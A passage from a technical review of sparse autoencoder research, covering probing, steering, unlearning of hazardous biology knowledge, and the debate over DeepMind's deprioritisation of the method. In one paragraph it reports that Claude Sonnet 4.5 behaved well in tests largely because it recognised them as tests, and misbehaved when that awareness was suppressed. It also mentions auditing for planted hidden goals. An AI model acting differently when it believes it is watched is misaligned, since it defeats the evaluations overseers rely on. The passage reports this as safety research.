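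Kantamneni and colleagues also tried something close to Marks's request to let a reader decide which latents a probe may use. They had one language model describe the top eight latents for each of three tasks, and another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for the living-room task and by 0.052 for a second task, while the third task needed all eight latents. The gains were much smaller than the losses caused by the shift. In these cases, accidental latents were a minor problem compared with latents that had sensible labels but stopped working on new data.

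An earlier study had been more favourable. In October 2024 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting misuse of biology. They used max-probing on the latents, and for their baseline they took the maximum of each number in the raw activation in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues objected that this makes a poor baseline, since the separate numbers in an activation rarely mean anything and their maxima mean little more. They built a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

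score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), with aₜ = exp(xₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ·q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, the vector q sets how much weight each token gets, and v serves as an ordinary probe's weights. On 60 of their datasets, taking maxima raised the SAE probes' win rate against last-token baselines from 2.2% to 19.6%. Adding the new probe to the baselines lowered the rate to 8.7%. The biology dataset was not public, so they could not check whether the same would have happened there, but their result shows that more than half of an apparent advantage can come from weak baselines.

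### Steering and concept detection

Steering means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations, usually by adding a steering vector w with some strength α:

h → h + αw

An autoencoder supplies a candidate vector for each of its many latents. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these vectors with other methods on 500 concepts, at two layers each of a 2-billion and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model. The concepts came from published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. A language model wrote 144 training examples per concept, as well as harder test examples that used related words in a different sense.

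A language model scored steering by rating each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction, and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any of them is zero. The table gives averages over the two models and their layers.

| Method | Detection, AUROC | Steering, 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
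| LoRA finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a new supervised method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with training labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

LoRA is a form of finetuning that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, so the autoencoder's average of 0.165 means that at least five in six of its steered answers failed completely on at least one of the three points.

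Linear probes beat autoencoders at detecting harmful intent but were worse at steering. A good detector can be a bad steering vector. Suppose one number in the activation is the concept plus some noise, and a second number is the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Steering with those weights adds them to the activation, which also changes the second number, even though it has nothing to do with the concept. Different tools therefore beat the autoencoder on different tasks. This weakens the idea that one simple method has made autoencoders obsolete, but it doesn't make them a better practical choice, since a practitioner can switch tools.

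The autoencoders' labels caused most of their shortfall in detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples instead of the published label to find the best latent, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about nine tenths of the gap to the linear probe. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the automatic labels were often shallow and that this partly explained the poor scores. The detection test was also rather easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

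Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that better labels could improve steering too. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag posts by topic, and looked for latents that fire on a large share of the words in posts with a given tag. They dropped rare tags and latents with little influence on the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still not as well as prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their published labels scored poorly, as SAE latents had in AxBench.

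This is good evidence that some latents control what their labels describe. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept the 50 best matches, so they measured how well the autoencoder's best latents steer, while a practitioner usually starts with a concept and needs a latent for it. The LoRA score also came from AxBench's concepts, not from the forum topics, which seem to have been easier, since prompting did better on them too.

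### Removing dangerous knowledge

A developer might want a model to lose its knowledge of a subject such as biological weapons while keeping everything else. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to do this by suppressing latents that fire often on biosecurity papers but rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents fired, they replaced its value with a fixed negative number. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, using only those it had answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the four options, to exclude lucky guesses.

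In a case study, suppressing a single latent for evolution and natural selection changed the model's answer to a question about antibiotic resistance in bats, but setting the latent to zero was not enough. The model still gave the right answer with a probability above 0.99 at zero, and gave a particular wrong answer with the same confidence when the latent was set to about −20. Removing knowledge across many questions took 10 or more latents, and the side effects grew. Compared with RMU, a finetuning method that disrupts the model's activations on dangerous text, intervening with the autoencoder did more damage to the model's answers to unrelated multiple-choice questions but less to its prediction of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either autoencoders or the methods for intervening with them would have to improve a great deal.

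A month after DeepMind's announcement, *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (Muhamed, Bonato et al., 2025) reversed the ranking with a better way of intervening. The method computes the share of a prompt's tokens on which any of the selected latents fires. If that share exceeds a threshold, it suppresses the latents on every token. Otherwise it does not intervene. The table shows the percentage of the dangerous questions that Gemma 2 2B still answered correctly with each method. Random guessing would give 25%.

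| Method | Dangerous questions still answered correctly | Unrelated questions still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues' latent suppression | 59.22% | 99.03% |
| RMU finetuning | 50.00% | 99.47% |
| Muhamed and colleagues' conditional suppression | 29.64% | 99.34% |

This is the clearest reversal of a result DeepMind had relied on, and it didn't require a new kind of autoencoder. It also shows how hard it is to blame a tool for a failure when nobody knows the best way to use it. It is less clear how much the autoencoder itself contributed. Muhamed and colleagues compared their method with six others, none of which decided for each whole prompt whether to intervene. A linear probe could also make that decision, and a steering vector could then do the disrupting. Nobody has tested that combination, so the gain may come mostly from intervening selectively. The researchers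 set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary passages in their reference text would exceed it and trigger the suppression by mistake.

### Other exceptions, and how independent the failures were

The best-known practical success by March 2025 was *Sieve* (Karvonen, Pai and colleagues, 2024). A company that used language models to write software tests wanted the models to stop using regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. According to Marks, the company had already tried better prompts and a second model that rewrote the answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained autoencoders on Python code, used them to detect when a regular expression was coming, and steered the model away from it. This worked better than using directions found by supervised probing. Marks thought that, if the result held up, it would be the first known use of autoencoders on a problem someone had run into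 in practice.

Smith and colleagues accepted the comparison but called the few positive cases somewhat niche or contrived. An autoencoder is likely to give a simple concept, such as whether code contains a regular expression, its own latent, but harmful intent is probably harder to capture this way. The company also hadn't put the method into production.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised a broader objection in connection with its work on detecting personal data for the Japanese company Rakuten. It argued that earlier evaluations had mostly used well-defined tasks with clean labels and little distribution shift, so they might underestimate how well autoencoders perform in real use. The objection applies more to AxBench than to the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted labels and shifted the test data. However, they corrupted the labels at random, whereas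 human labellers make systematic mistakes, which a dense probe can learn as if they were part of the concept.

One finding by Kantamneni and colleagues supports this part of Goodfire's argument. They had three language models vote on 1,000 examples from a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and the vote differed from the dataset's label on a quarter of them. On those examples, a single latent for ungrammatical text matched the vote far more often than logistic regression did, because logistic regression was trained on the bad labels and the latent had formed without labels. Detecting personal data could be a similar case, since developers may have to train on artificial examples if real customer messages are private. It would become a firm counterexample if an SAE probe beat dense probes that had the same data and as much tuning.

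The four studies shared researchers and materials, so they were not fully independent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda signed DeepMind's post and co-wrote the 113-dataset study, and Conmy co-wrote the unlearning study. More importantly, the main results of all four came from Gemma 2 models and used Gemma Scope autoencoders or, in DeepMind's own test, finetuned versions of them. A fault specific to those autoencoders could have caused all four failures. Kantamneni and colleagues partly ruled this out by repeating their core tests on Llama 3.1 8B with another group's autoencoders. They also compared eight designs on a smaller Gemma model and found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

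All four tests also began with a concept that the researchers could name and label in advance, which is where supervised methods are strongest. The failures are therefore good evidence about such tasks, but for other uses of autoencoders they count as much closer to one observation than four.

### Five flaws in the dictionaries

The team also had reason to expect such failures, because autoencoders had several known defects. One is feature absorption, which the sparsity penalty encourages. Suppose that on the word "dog" a model's activation contains one direction for "animal" and another for what is specific to dogs. If an autoencoder has a latent for each direction, both are active and the penalty is 2λ. If its dog latent instead learns the sum of the two directions, that latent alone reconstructs the activation just as well, and the penalty is only λ. The animal latent then fires on cats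 and horses but not on dogs, an exception readers couldn't learn from its label.

Smith and colleagues were encouraged by Matryoshka autoencoders, which had substantially reduced absorption. These train nested dictionaries of several sizes, so that the smallest has to rely on general concepts. But they were the newest of the eight designs that Kantamneni and colleagues compared, and they brought no clear improvement in probing.

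Autoencoders also miss concepts altogether. Korznikov and colleagues measured this on synthetic data made from 3,200 known features. In their more realistic setting, the most common features appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs they tested reproduced about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them, including the JumpReLU type that DeepMind uses, recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every sample, recovered 43%. All four found mainly the most common features.

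The frequencies explain how an autoencoder can miss so much and still reconstruct well. They are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10^−5.5 to 10^−1.2, so the most common 9% of features are those above 10^−1.59, or about 0.026. Their share of all feature appearances is

(0.063 − 0.026) / 0.063 ≈ 0.59

where 0.063 is the highest frequency and the lowest is too small to matter. An autoencoder that finds only those features therefore accounts for more than half of the activity in the data. Training rewards it for common features, whereas a safety researcher may care most about a rare one. Real activations may be kinder than this test, because Korznikov and colleagues drew their feature directions at random, and a language model's concepts presumably have more structure. TopK's score also shows that the design matters. When all features were equally common, it recovered 99.9% of them,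 while BatchTopK, a close relative, found 3 out of 3,200.

Low sensitivity is a different problem, in which a latent exists for a concept but often fails to fire when the concept is present. The living-room latent that didn't fire on French text is an example. Researchers usually label a latent by looking at passages where it fires, which tends to hide this problem because they never see the passages where it should have fired but didn't.

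Weak activations are also often hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues remarked that when one enters an arbitrary sentence into Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, the latents that activate don't seem to have clear explanations. Labels mostly describe a latent's strongest activations, and its weaker ones may mean something looser. The evolution latent that Farrell and colleagues suppressed reached 10.88 on biosecurity text, in passages about mutation and natural selection. On ordinary web text it never exceeded 2.6, and it also fired on mentions of survival and advantages. Someone relying on the label could mistake a passage about competitive advantages for one about evolution.

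The last flaw is that autoencoders never reproduce an activation exactly, and the missing part can matter, as it seems to have done for the probes that DeepMind trained on reconstructions. Steering experiments often add the missing part back. Jørgensen and Hansen, for instance, compute the error x − x̂, edit one latent, decode the result, and add the error to it before the model continues. This keeps the rest of the model's behaviour intact, but the model still depends on something the dictionary doesn't describe.

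### What better reconstruction had taught the team

For most of 2024, researchers compared autoencoders by how well they reconstructed activations at a given L0. DeepMind's own JumpReLU design was an advance by this measure. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team wrote that it had made significant tactical errors and had progressed much more slowly than it could have. It had taken up autoencoders hoping to get a readable version of any activation, but it learned little about whether that was possible from the field's six months of work after the first prominent results in 2023.

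The team explained that nobody knew how to interpret the score. An autoencoder with no error would be wonderful but is unrealistic. If a new design cuts the error from, say, 20% to 15%, researchers can't tell whether it has become more useful, because no one knows how much error a given use can tolerate. The remaining error may be harmless noise or may contain the one concept that matters. By late 2025 the team saw no sign that the error would go away.

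The DeepMind team had learned far more from testing autoencoders on tasks such as detecting harmful intent. It added a more recent example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly in these tests, largely because it could tell that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did not beat it.

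Korznikov and colleagues later gave this complaint about metrics a sharper form. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B alongside crippled versions, in which either the latents' directions or the weights that decide when a latent fires stayed at or near random values. The crippled versions scored almost as well on the field's standard measures:

| Measure | Crippled | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
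| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted editing of facts | 0.73 | 0.72 |

If such different autoencoders get nearly the same scores, a high score can't show that an autoencoder has found the model's concepts. But one of the crippled "random" versions still had a good deal of room to learn, because each direction could move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, so a random starting direction is nearly at right angles to any given target. Even within the limit, a latent can turn far enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with that target.

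The study supports the team's view of reconstruction but complicates its proposal to judge autoencoders by tasks instead. Scores on two such tasks, sparse probing and fact editing, barely differed between the two groups of autoencoders. A task has to be hard enough that a better dictionary would visibly improve the results. The team's own harmful-intent test was too easy, since a dense probe was already nearly perfect on it.

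### What would reverse the judgment

By December 2025 the team wanted to judge even the most ambitious interpretability work by what it achieves on tasks. Lower reconstruction error alone would therefore not bring the team back to sparse autoencoder research. Reducing feature absorption might count as progress on a core problem, but given its experience with metrics, the team would presumably still want to see what the improvement makes possible.

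The most convincing evidence for sparse autoencoders would be repeated wins over well-tuned simpler methods, across several models, on tasks people care about. Both sides would need the same labelled examples, and researchers would have to choose the latent without looking at the test data. The unlearning results already come fairly close to this standard. The obvious next experiment is to replace the autoencoder in Muhamed and colleagues' method with a linear probe and a steering vector. If the autoencoder version still won clearly, that result would overturn one of the failures DeepMind cited and provide the kind of success it had been looking for. A similar test for steering would fix the concepts in advance and compare LoRA, prompting and relabelled latents on them.

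Even several wins over simpler methods might not justify using sparse autoencoders, since Smith and colleagues also counted the compute needed to train them and the research effort behind them. The team therefore also suggested finding ways to train autoencoders of acceptable quality with much less compute. A modest advantage could then more easily justify their use, though this would not restore the hope of a complete list of the model's concepts.

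## The view that sparse autoencoders are for finding what nobody looked for

Every test in DeepMind's argument started from a concept someone had already named. Tom McGrath, a co-founder of Goodfire, was puzzled by the team's decision and suspected that he and the team disagreed about what interpretability is for. In an exchange on X that Marks copied under the announcement, McGrath wrote that he preferred to talk about "interpreter models" instead of autoencoders because he cared more about the goal than the method. He was excited by unsupervised learning, which he called "the only way to actually learn something new". Neel Nanda answered that finding unknown unknowns "remains promising but is a weaker claim alone", and that his team had tested the other hopes for autoencoders, which were that they would represent concepts crisply and completely.

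### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, that the published results follow a pattern. Autoencoders may be poor at tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, they argued, but still be powerful tools for tasks where the concept is the answer. Probing, steering and unlearning are of the first kind, as when a researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs. Asking what makes people click on a headline is of the second kind. The "unknown" concept can be a familiar one. Everyone knows what surprise is, but a researcher may not know beforehand that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks.

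The table applies the distinction to the main results.

| Task | Who or what supplies the concept | How autoencoders did |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful intent | The researcher | Worse than a linear probe |
| Probing on 113 datasets | The researcher | No average gain |
| Steering towards 500 concepts | The researcher | Worse than prompting and finetuning |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | The researcher | No clear gain at first, a large one with a new way of intervening |
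| Keeping regular expressions out of code | The researcher | Better than supervised directions |
| Explaining a target variable in labelled text | The method | More significant hypotheses than rival methods |
| Finding flaws in datasets | The method | Useful, but a linear probe exposed similar flaws |

All the losses involve known concepts, as the distinction predicts, but so do some of the wins. Peng and colleagues accept this and don't rule out autoencoders becoming useful for known concepts.

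The pattern may also partly reflect how researchers test methods on each kind of task. When the concept is known, they can score results against correct answers, so it is easy to compare a sparse autoencoder with a strong baseline and see whether it does worse. Discovery tasks usually lack such answers, and researchers can report an interesting finding without checking whether a simpler method would have found it too.

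Still, there are good reasons to expect sparse autoencoders to be somewhat more useful for discovery than for detecting known concepts. Peng and colleagues point out that many other methods work well for known concepts, including prompting an instruction-tuned model. Few methods can list thousands of candidate concepts from which a researcher can pick the relevant ones. Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. A latent that fires on only half of the headlines about protests would be a poor detector, but it may be enough to give a researcher the idea that protest affects clicks. The researcher can then have people or a language model label every headline for protest and test the idea without the latent.

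This check catches false leads but not omissions, because nobody thinks to test a concept that has no latent in the dictionary. In synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, most designs recovered less than a tenth of the true features, which suggests that omissions could be common, especially among rare concepts. Omissions matter less to a social scientist looking for a few new hypotheses than to a safety team that needs to know whether it has missed something.

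### Was the comparison unfair?

The commenter who suggested that an autoencoder might capture a slightly different concept of harmful intent from the one in the benchmarks compared it to a general commanding foreign troops. If the troops' idea of honour differs subtly from his, understanding it will help him predict what they do, but won't necessarily help him get them to fight honourably by his standards. The analogy also supports DeepMind's side, because its team wanted to detect harm by a human standard.

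It is possible to estimate how much a small difference between the two concepts could cost. Suppose each concept gives every prompt a score, the two scores follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the benchmark labels the upper half of its own scores as harmful. A classifier that ranks prompts perfectly by the model's concept then gets

AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) · arcsin(ρ/√2)

With the commenter's correlation of 0.98, this is about 0.987. The dense probe scored about 0.999, so even a near-perfect match between the concepts would lower the score by about 0.01. Real benchmarks probably contain fewer borderline prompts than this calculation assumes, which would make the drop smaller. But the two concepts could also differ on disguised requests, as harm and refusal did in the experiment by Yeo and colleagues, and the drop would then be much larger.

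A difference between the autoencoder's concepts and human ones might explain why the sparse probes did worse, but it can't easily explain the drop on reconstructions. The probe on reconstructions was trained on the benchmark's labels and could combine any of the autoencoder's concepts to form the human one.

The commenter's alternative, predicting the model's behaviour, would be a fair test only if the dense probe were also trained on that behaviour. Yeo and colleagues trained both probes on plainly worded requests, where harm and refusal mostly go together, so the dense probe had little chance to learn to tell them apart. A dense probe trained to predict refusal, on examples that included the model complying with disguised harmful requests, might have matched the latents.

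The same commenter made a more technical complaint, that latents are "basically linear" and contain less information than the activations, so a probe on latents can learn only a subset of what a linear probe can. The part about information is right, because the latents are computed from the activation and can't add anything to it. The part about subsets holds only roughly, because each JumpReLU latent passes its weighted sum zᵢ through a threshold θᵢ:

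fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

A probe on the latents computes the score s = c + Σᵢ vᵢfᵢ. As long as the same latents stay active, s is a linear function of the activation, and a dense probe could compute the same score. Whenever a latent switches on or off, s becomes a different linear function.

For example, suppose z runs from very negative to very positive sentiment, and the property is strong emotion of either kind. One latent fires when z is above 1 and another when z is below −1. A probe that adds the two gives high scores at both ends and zero in the middle. A linear probe along z has to score one end highest and the other lowest, so its AUROC is 0.5 if the two ends are equally common.

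An autoencoder can therefore make some properties easier to read than they are in the raw activations. In practice this hasn't helped much with known concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues' baselines included small neural networks and decision-tree methods, which can learn non-linear functions of the raw activations, and adding SAE probes still brought no gain on average. Compared with a linear probe on the raw activations, a probe on only a few latents also loses far more linear functions than it gains non-linear ones.

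### Flaws in datasets

DeepMind's own example of discovery came from the harmful-intent experiment. When Smith and colleagues saw that a question-mark latent separated their training sets, they looked at the prompts and realised that the harmful examples were all instructions and only the harmless set contained questions. The team wasn't sure it would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless it had read through the data by hand.

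Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in two datasets. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, one latent distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The other dataset, CoLA, contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and some of the labels were wrong. The researchers first suspected this because a latent for ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical. A vote of language models overturned a quarter of the labels, but native speakers in an earlier check had disagreed with 13%, so the vote may overstate the problem.

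They then tried to find the same flaws without an autoencoder. They ran an ordinary linear probe for ChatGPT text over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and it scored highest on punctuation. For CoLA, they read the sentences that were labeled grammatical but that a linear probe classified as ungrammatical, and most of these were in fact ungrammatical. So the autoencoder wasn't necessary for either discovery, at least in principle. But the researchers already knew what the flaws were when they examined the probes' output. Someone who didn't might take a list of punctuation marks for noise, whereas a latent comes with a label and examples.

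Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledged that a probe gives only one coarse direction, while a set of latents can show several independent patterns of different importance. This difference should matter most in a dataset with many flaws, where a probe's top examples would mix them together.

The grammar latent beat the linear probe on the mislabelled sentences, so it was good at exposing bad labels. But over all the sentences the two agreed with the vote about equally often, so the latent must have done worse on the rest. A lead of 30 percentage points on the mislabelled quarter, for instance, would mean a deficit of 10 points on the other three quarters.

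### Latents for familiar and unfamiliar names

Discoveries about datasets don't tell us much about the model. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found something closer to a fact about the model itself. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each latent and each type of entity, they subtracted how often the latent fired on unknown entities from how often it fired on known ones. The latent's score was the lowest of the four differences, so one that fired only on famous players would score low because it wouldn't separate known songs from unknown ones.

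The best latents worked for all four entity types. One fired on real names such as LeBron James, and another on invented or obscure ones such as "Wilson Brown". Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat model with these latents. Strengthening the latent for unknown entities made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the one for known entities reduced refusals slightly and could make the model produce made-up facts about a nonexistent player. The effects were weaker in the two larger models they tested. The autoencoders had been trained on the base model, before it learned to refuse such questions, which suggests that later training used a distinction already present in the model.

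Ferrando and colleagues began with labels for known and unknown entities and searched for latents that matched them, so they did not discover something nobody had looked for. A linear probe or a difference in means could have used the same labels. In their steering tests, they compared the latents with random latents. This shows that steering strongly in just any direction would not have caused the refusals, but a simpler method might still have found an equally good direction. The autoencoder's contribution may have been to show that one latent covers players, films, cities and songs. Training a probe only on players and testing it on the other three types would show whether finding that generality required an autoencoder.

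Peng and colleagues rely on a different example. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model writing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active at the end of that line, before the model began the second. Intervening on them confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. Nobody had supplied a labelled set of planned rhymes, so this example fits the idea of discovery better. Lindsey and colleagues used a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder.

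### Hypotheses from labelled text

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) provides the best comparison with rival methods. The same five people wrote *Position*, so the argument for discovery relies on their own method. That method, HypotheSAEs, starts with texts and a target variable, such as headlines and the clicks they received. It trains an autoencoder on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise whole texts. It then picks the latents that best predict the target and has a language model describe each one. The descriptions are the hypotheses, for example that headlines containing a question for the reader get fewer clicks.

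A description may not match its latent exactly, so a predictive latent could still produce a bad hypothesis. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on this loss. Let Y be the target, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let S(Z) be the difference in average Y between texts where the latent fires and texts where it doesn't, and let S(Ẑ) be the same difference for texts with and without the described concept. Then

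S(Ẑ) ≥ S(Z) − δ, with δ = (1 − m) / q

Here m measures how well the latent and its description agree. It is the share of texts with the concept among those on which the latent fires, or the share of texts with the concept on which the latent fires, whichever is smaller. Similarly, q is the share of all texts without the concept or the share on which the latent doesn't fire, whichever is smaller. Suppose a latent separates headlines by 0.30, m is 0.85 and q is 0.95. Then δ is about 0.16, and the concept described in words must separate them by at least 0.14. If m falls to 0.7, δ rises to about 0.32 and no separation is guaranteed, though the hypothesis may still be true. The method therefore depends heavily on clear latents, but they needn't be perfect.

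The researchers tried to explain clicks on headlines, the party of speakers in the US Congress, and ratings in restaurant reviews. Of the 60 hypotheses HypotheSAEs produced, 45 were statistically significant, compared with 24 for the best of three rival methods. On synthetic data with known answers, HypotheSAEs also recovered the right hypotheses better, by at least 0.06 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false finds. Peng and colleagues isolated what the autoencoder adds by choosing features directly from the embeddings instead, and they report that this gave worse hypotheses.

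Others have since built on the method. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) changes the selection step so that researchers can hold other variables constant. Otherwise, a hypothesis about a speaker's party might really reflect the year of the speech. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the approach to AI-written text and finds linguistic cues that make strong classifiers.

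These are real successes at analyzing text. An autoencoder trained on embeddings of headlines helps explain why people click, but it doesn't reveal what a language model computes when it answers a question, let alone what goals the model has.

### Clustering, or having a language model read the data

A discovery tool also has to compete with easier ways of exploring data. A member of DeepMind's team wrote in the discussion that autoencoders belong with clustering and other unsupervised techniques, and aren't going to find the "true representational directions" a model uses. The team member was unsure whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that work without access to a model's internals or without a large initial investment. Marks agreed with the comparison to clustering and wrote that he had always treated autoencoders that way.

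Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested part of this view in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. Two of the paper's five authors, Lewis Smith and Neel Nanda, had signed DeepMind's announcement. The researchers fed documents to a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and recorded the highest value that each latent in the model's autoencoder reached in each document. The documents could come from any source, including other models.

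In one experiment they looked for pairs of concepts that occur together more often than expected. They planted ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. They scored each pair of latents by

NPMI = ln[p(i,j) / (p(i)·p(j))] / (−ln p(i,j))

where p(i) is the share of documents on which latent i fires and p(i,j) the share on which both fire. The score is 0 for unrelated latents and 1 for latents that only fire together. If one latent fires on ten documents in a thousand and another on the same ten plus ten more, the score is ln 50 / ln 100, or about 0.85. A pattern in only 1% of the data can therefore stand out clearly. To skip obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet", the researchers kept only pairs whose labels had different meanings. This recovered the planted patterns. A language model that read the texts found them only some of the time, depending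 on the order in which it saw them.

The same approach found a real flaw in the training data of Tulu 3, an open chat model. Latents for maths, lists and mathematical formatting in the prompts co-occurred with a latent for hope in the replies, because many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". Jiang and colleagues then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu 3 had learned to use the phrase, even in answers to some coding problems that had several parts and a named character. The baseline, a language model that read the data, had missed the correlation. This is a better demonstration than the question-mark latent because the baseline failed and the finding led to a correct prediction about the model's behaviour.

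Clustering gave a less clear result. On written solutions to school maths problems, ordinary embeddings grouped the texts by subject, such as money or time. When the researchers kept only latents related to reasoning, the groups reflected how people explained their steps, for instance with "first" and "then". These groups were new and arguably more interesting, but no more clearly separated. When a language model sorted the solutions using only descriptions of the groups, it put 55% to 75% of them back into the right autoencoder group, compared with 42% to 98% for ordinary embeddings.

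Jiang and colleagues also had some success with known concepts. When they searched for texts showing a model stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned a text about loops, while the autoencoder found a text that repeated itself. Across six datasets, their method generally matched or beat the alternatives at such searches. The user names the property in advance in these searches, so whether a concept is already known doesn't fully predict where autoencoders help.

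On cost, the answer depends on who pays for the autoencoder. Comparing datasets with a language model alone used two to eight times as many tokens as doing it with latents. But Jiang and colleagues used an existing autoencoder from Goodfire, and a count of tokens leaves out the cost of training it. If training costs T, one analysis with latents costs c, and one with a language model costs r times as much, then the autoencoder pays for itself after

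n = T / ((r − 1)·c)

analyses. At r = 8, that takes a seventh as many analyses as at r = 2. For a public autoencoder with thousands of users, the training cost hardly matters. For a company that has to train one on its own new model, it may decide the question. HypotheSAEs largely avoids the problem because its autoencoders are small. It costs about as much as BERTopic, a standard clustering method for text, and over ten times less than recent methods that rely on language models throughout.

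The comparisons with language models may also soon be out of date. Jiang and colleagues mainly used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they chose for its low cost, and gave it the texts in batches of 1,000. A more capable model that can read more text at once might find patterns that this one missed.

### What remains in dispute

DeepMind's team concedes most of McGrath's point. It regards autoencoders as powerful for unsupervised discovery, and Nanda wrote in the exchange that most of their "cool applications" are of this kind. He wasn't sure whether discovery should be the field's central focus, but leaned towards yes. However, the team no longer accepts that success at discovery shows that a dictionary is complete or that its latents are the model's own concepts.

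The remaining disagreement is about how much discovery is worth. Someone who thinks the most important problems involve known dangers, such as detecting harmful requests, can accept everything Peng and colleagues say and still see little reason to improve autoencoders. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody had anticipated. For someone who attributes nearly all of its value to finding such problems, a method that sometimes does so is worth a lot of research, even if it does worse than other methods on every probing task.

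A blind competition could settle much of this. An outside group would plant common and rare flaws in several datasets and in models trained on them. Teams that don't know the flaws would get equal budgets, which would have to cover a fair share of training any autoencoder they use. One team would use autoencoder latents, another clusters of the raw activations, another the examples that score highest on linear probes, and another a current language model that reads the data and the model's answers. The organisers would count the flaws each team found and the false leads it reported. Auditing games, in which investigators search a model for a planted goal, already have roughly this form.

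Some of the flaws should be detectable only in the model's activations, with no trace in its training data or ordinary answers. If autoencoders did best on those flaws but worse than the language model on every flaw visible in text, they would be a poor choice for most of the uses Peng and colleagues propose but a good one for examining models that hide something.

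## The view that the results count against interpretability as a whole

McGrath thought DeepMind's team was undervaluing discovery. In the same exchange on X, Sam Marks wrote that the probing experiment showed the limits of interpretability in general, and that the team had made a bit of a mistake in presenting it as a finding about sparse autoencoders. If he is right, a better autoencoder might not have changed the outcome, and the result is also some reason to doubt the interpretability work the team was moving to.

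### From one lost comparison to a doubt about the field

Marks objected that the experiment tested a claim about sparse classifiers that could have been false even with a perfect autoencoder. He thought the claim might have been true, though he found the arguments for it somewhat weak, and he was grateful that Smith and colleagues had checked it. They wrote that, in hindsight, they were much more confused about whether even an optimal autoencoder should beat linear probes on out-of-distribution data.

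Marks does not count the linear probe's win as a success for interpretability, even though a probe reads a model's activations. Someone who trains a probe on labelled prompts and uses only its scores learns which prompts are harmful, but not how the model represents harm. Marks counts a probe used this way as a baseline from outside interpretability. By the same reasoning, a probe becomes an interpretability tool once a researcher studies what it responds to, as Kantamneni and colleagues did when they found that their probe for ChatGPT text scored punctuation highest.

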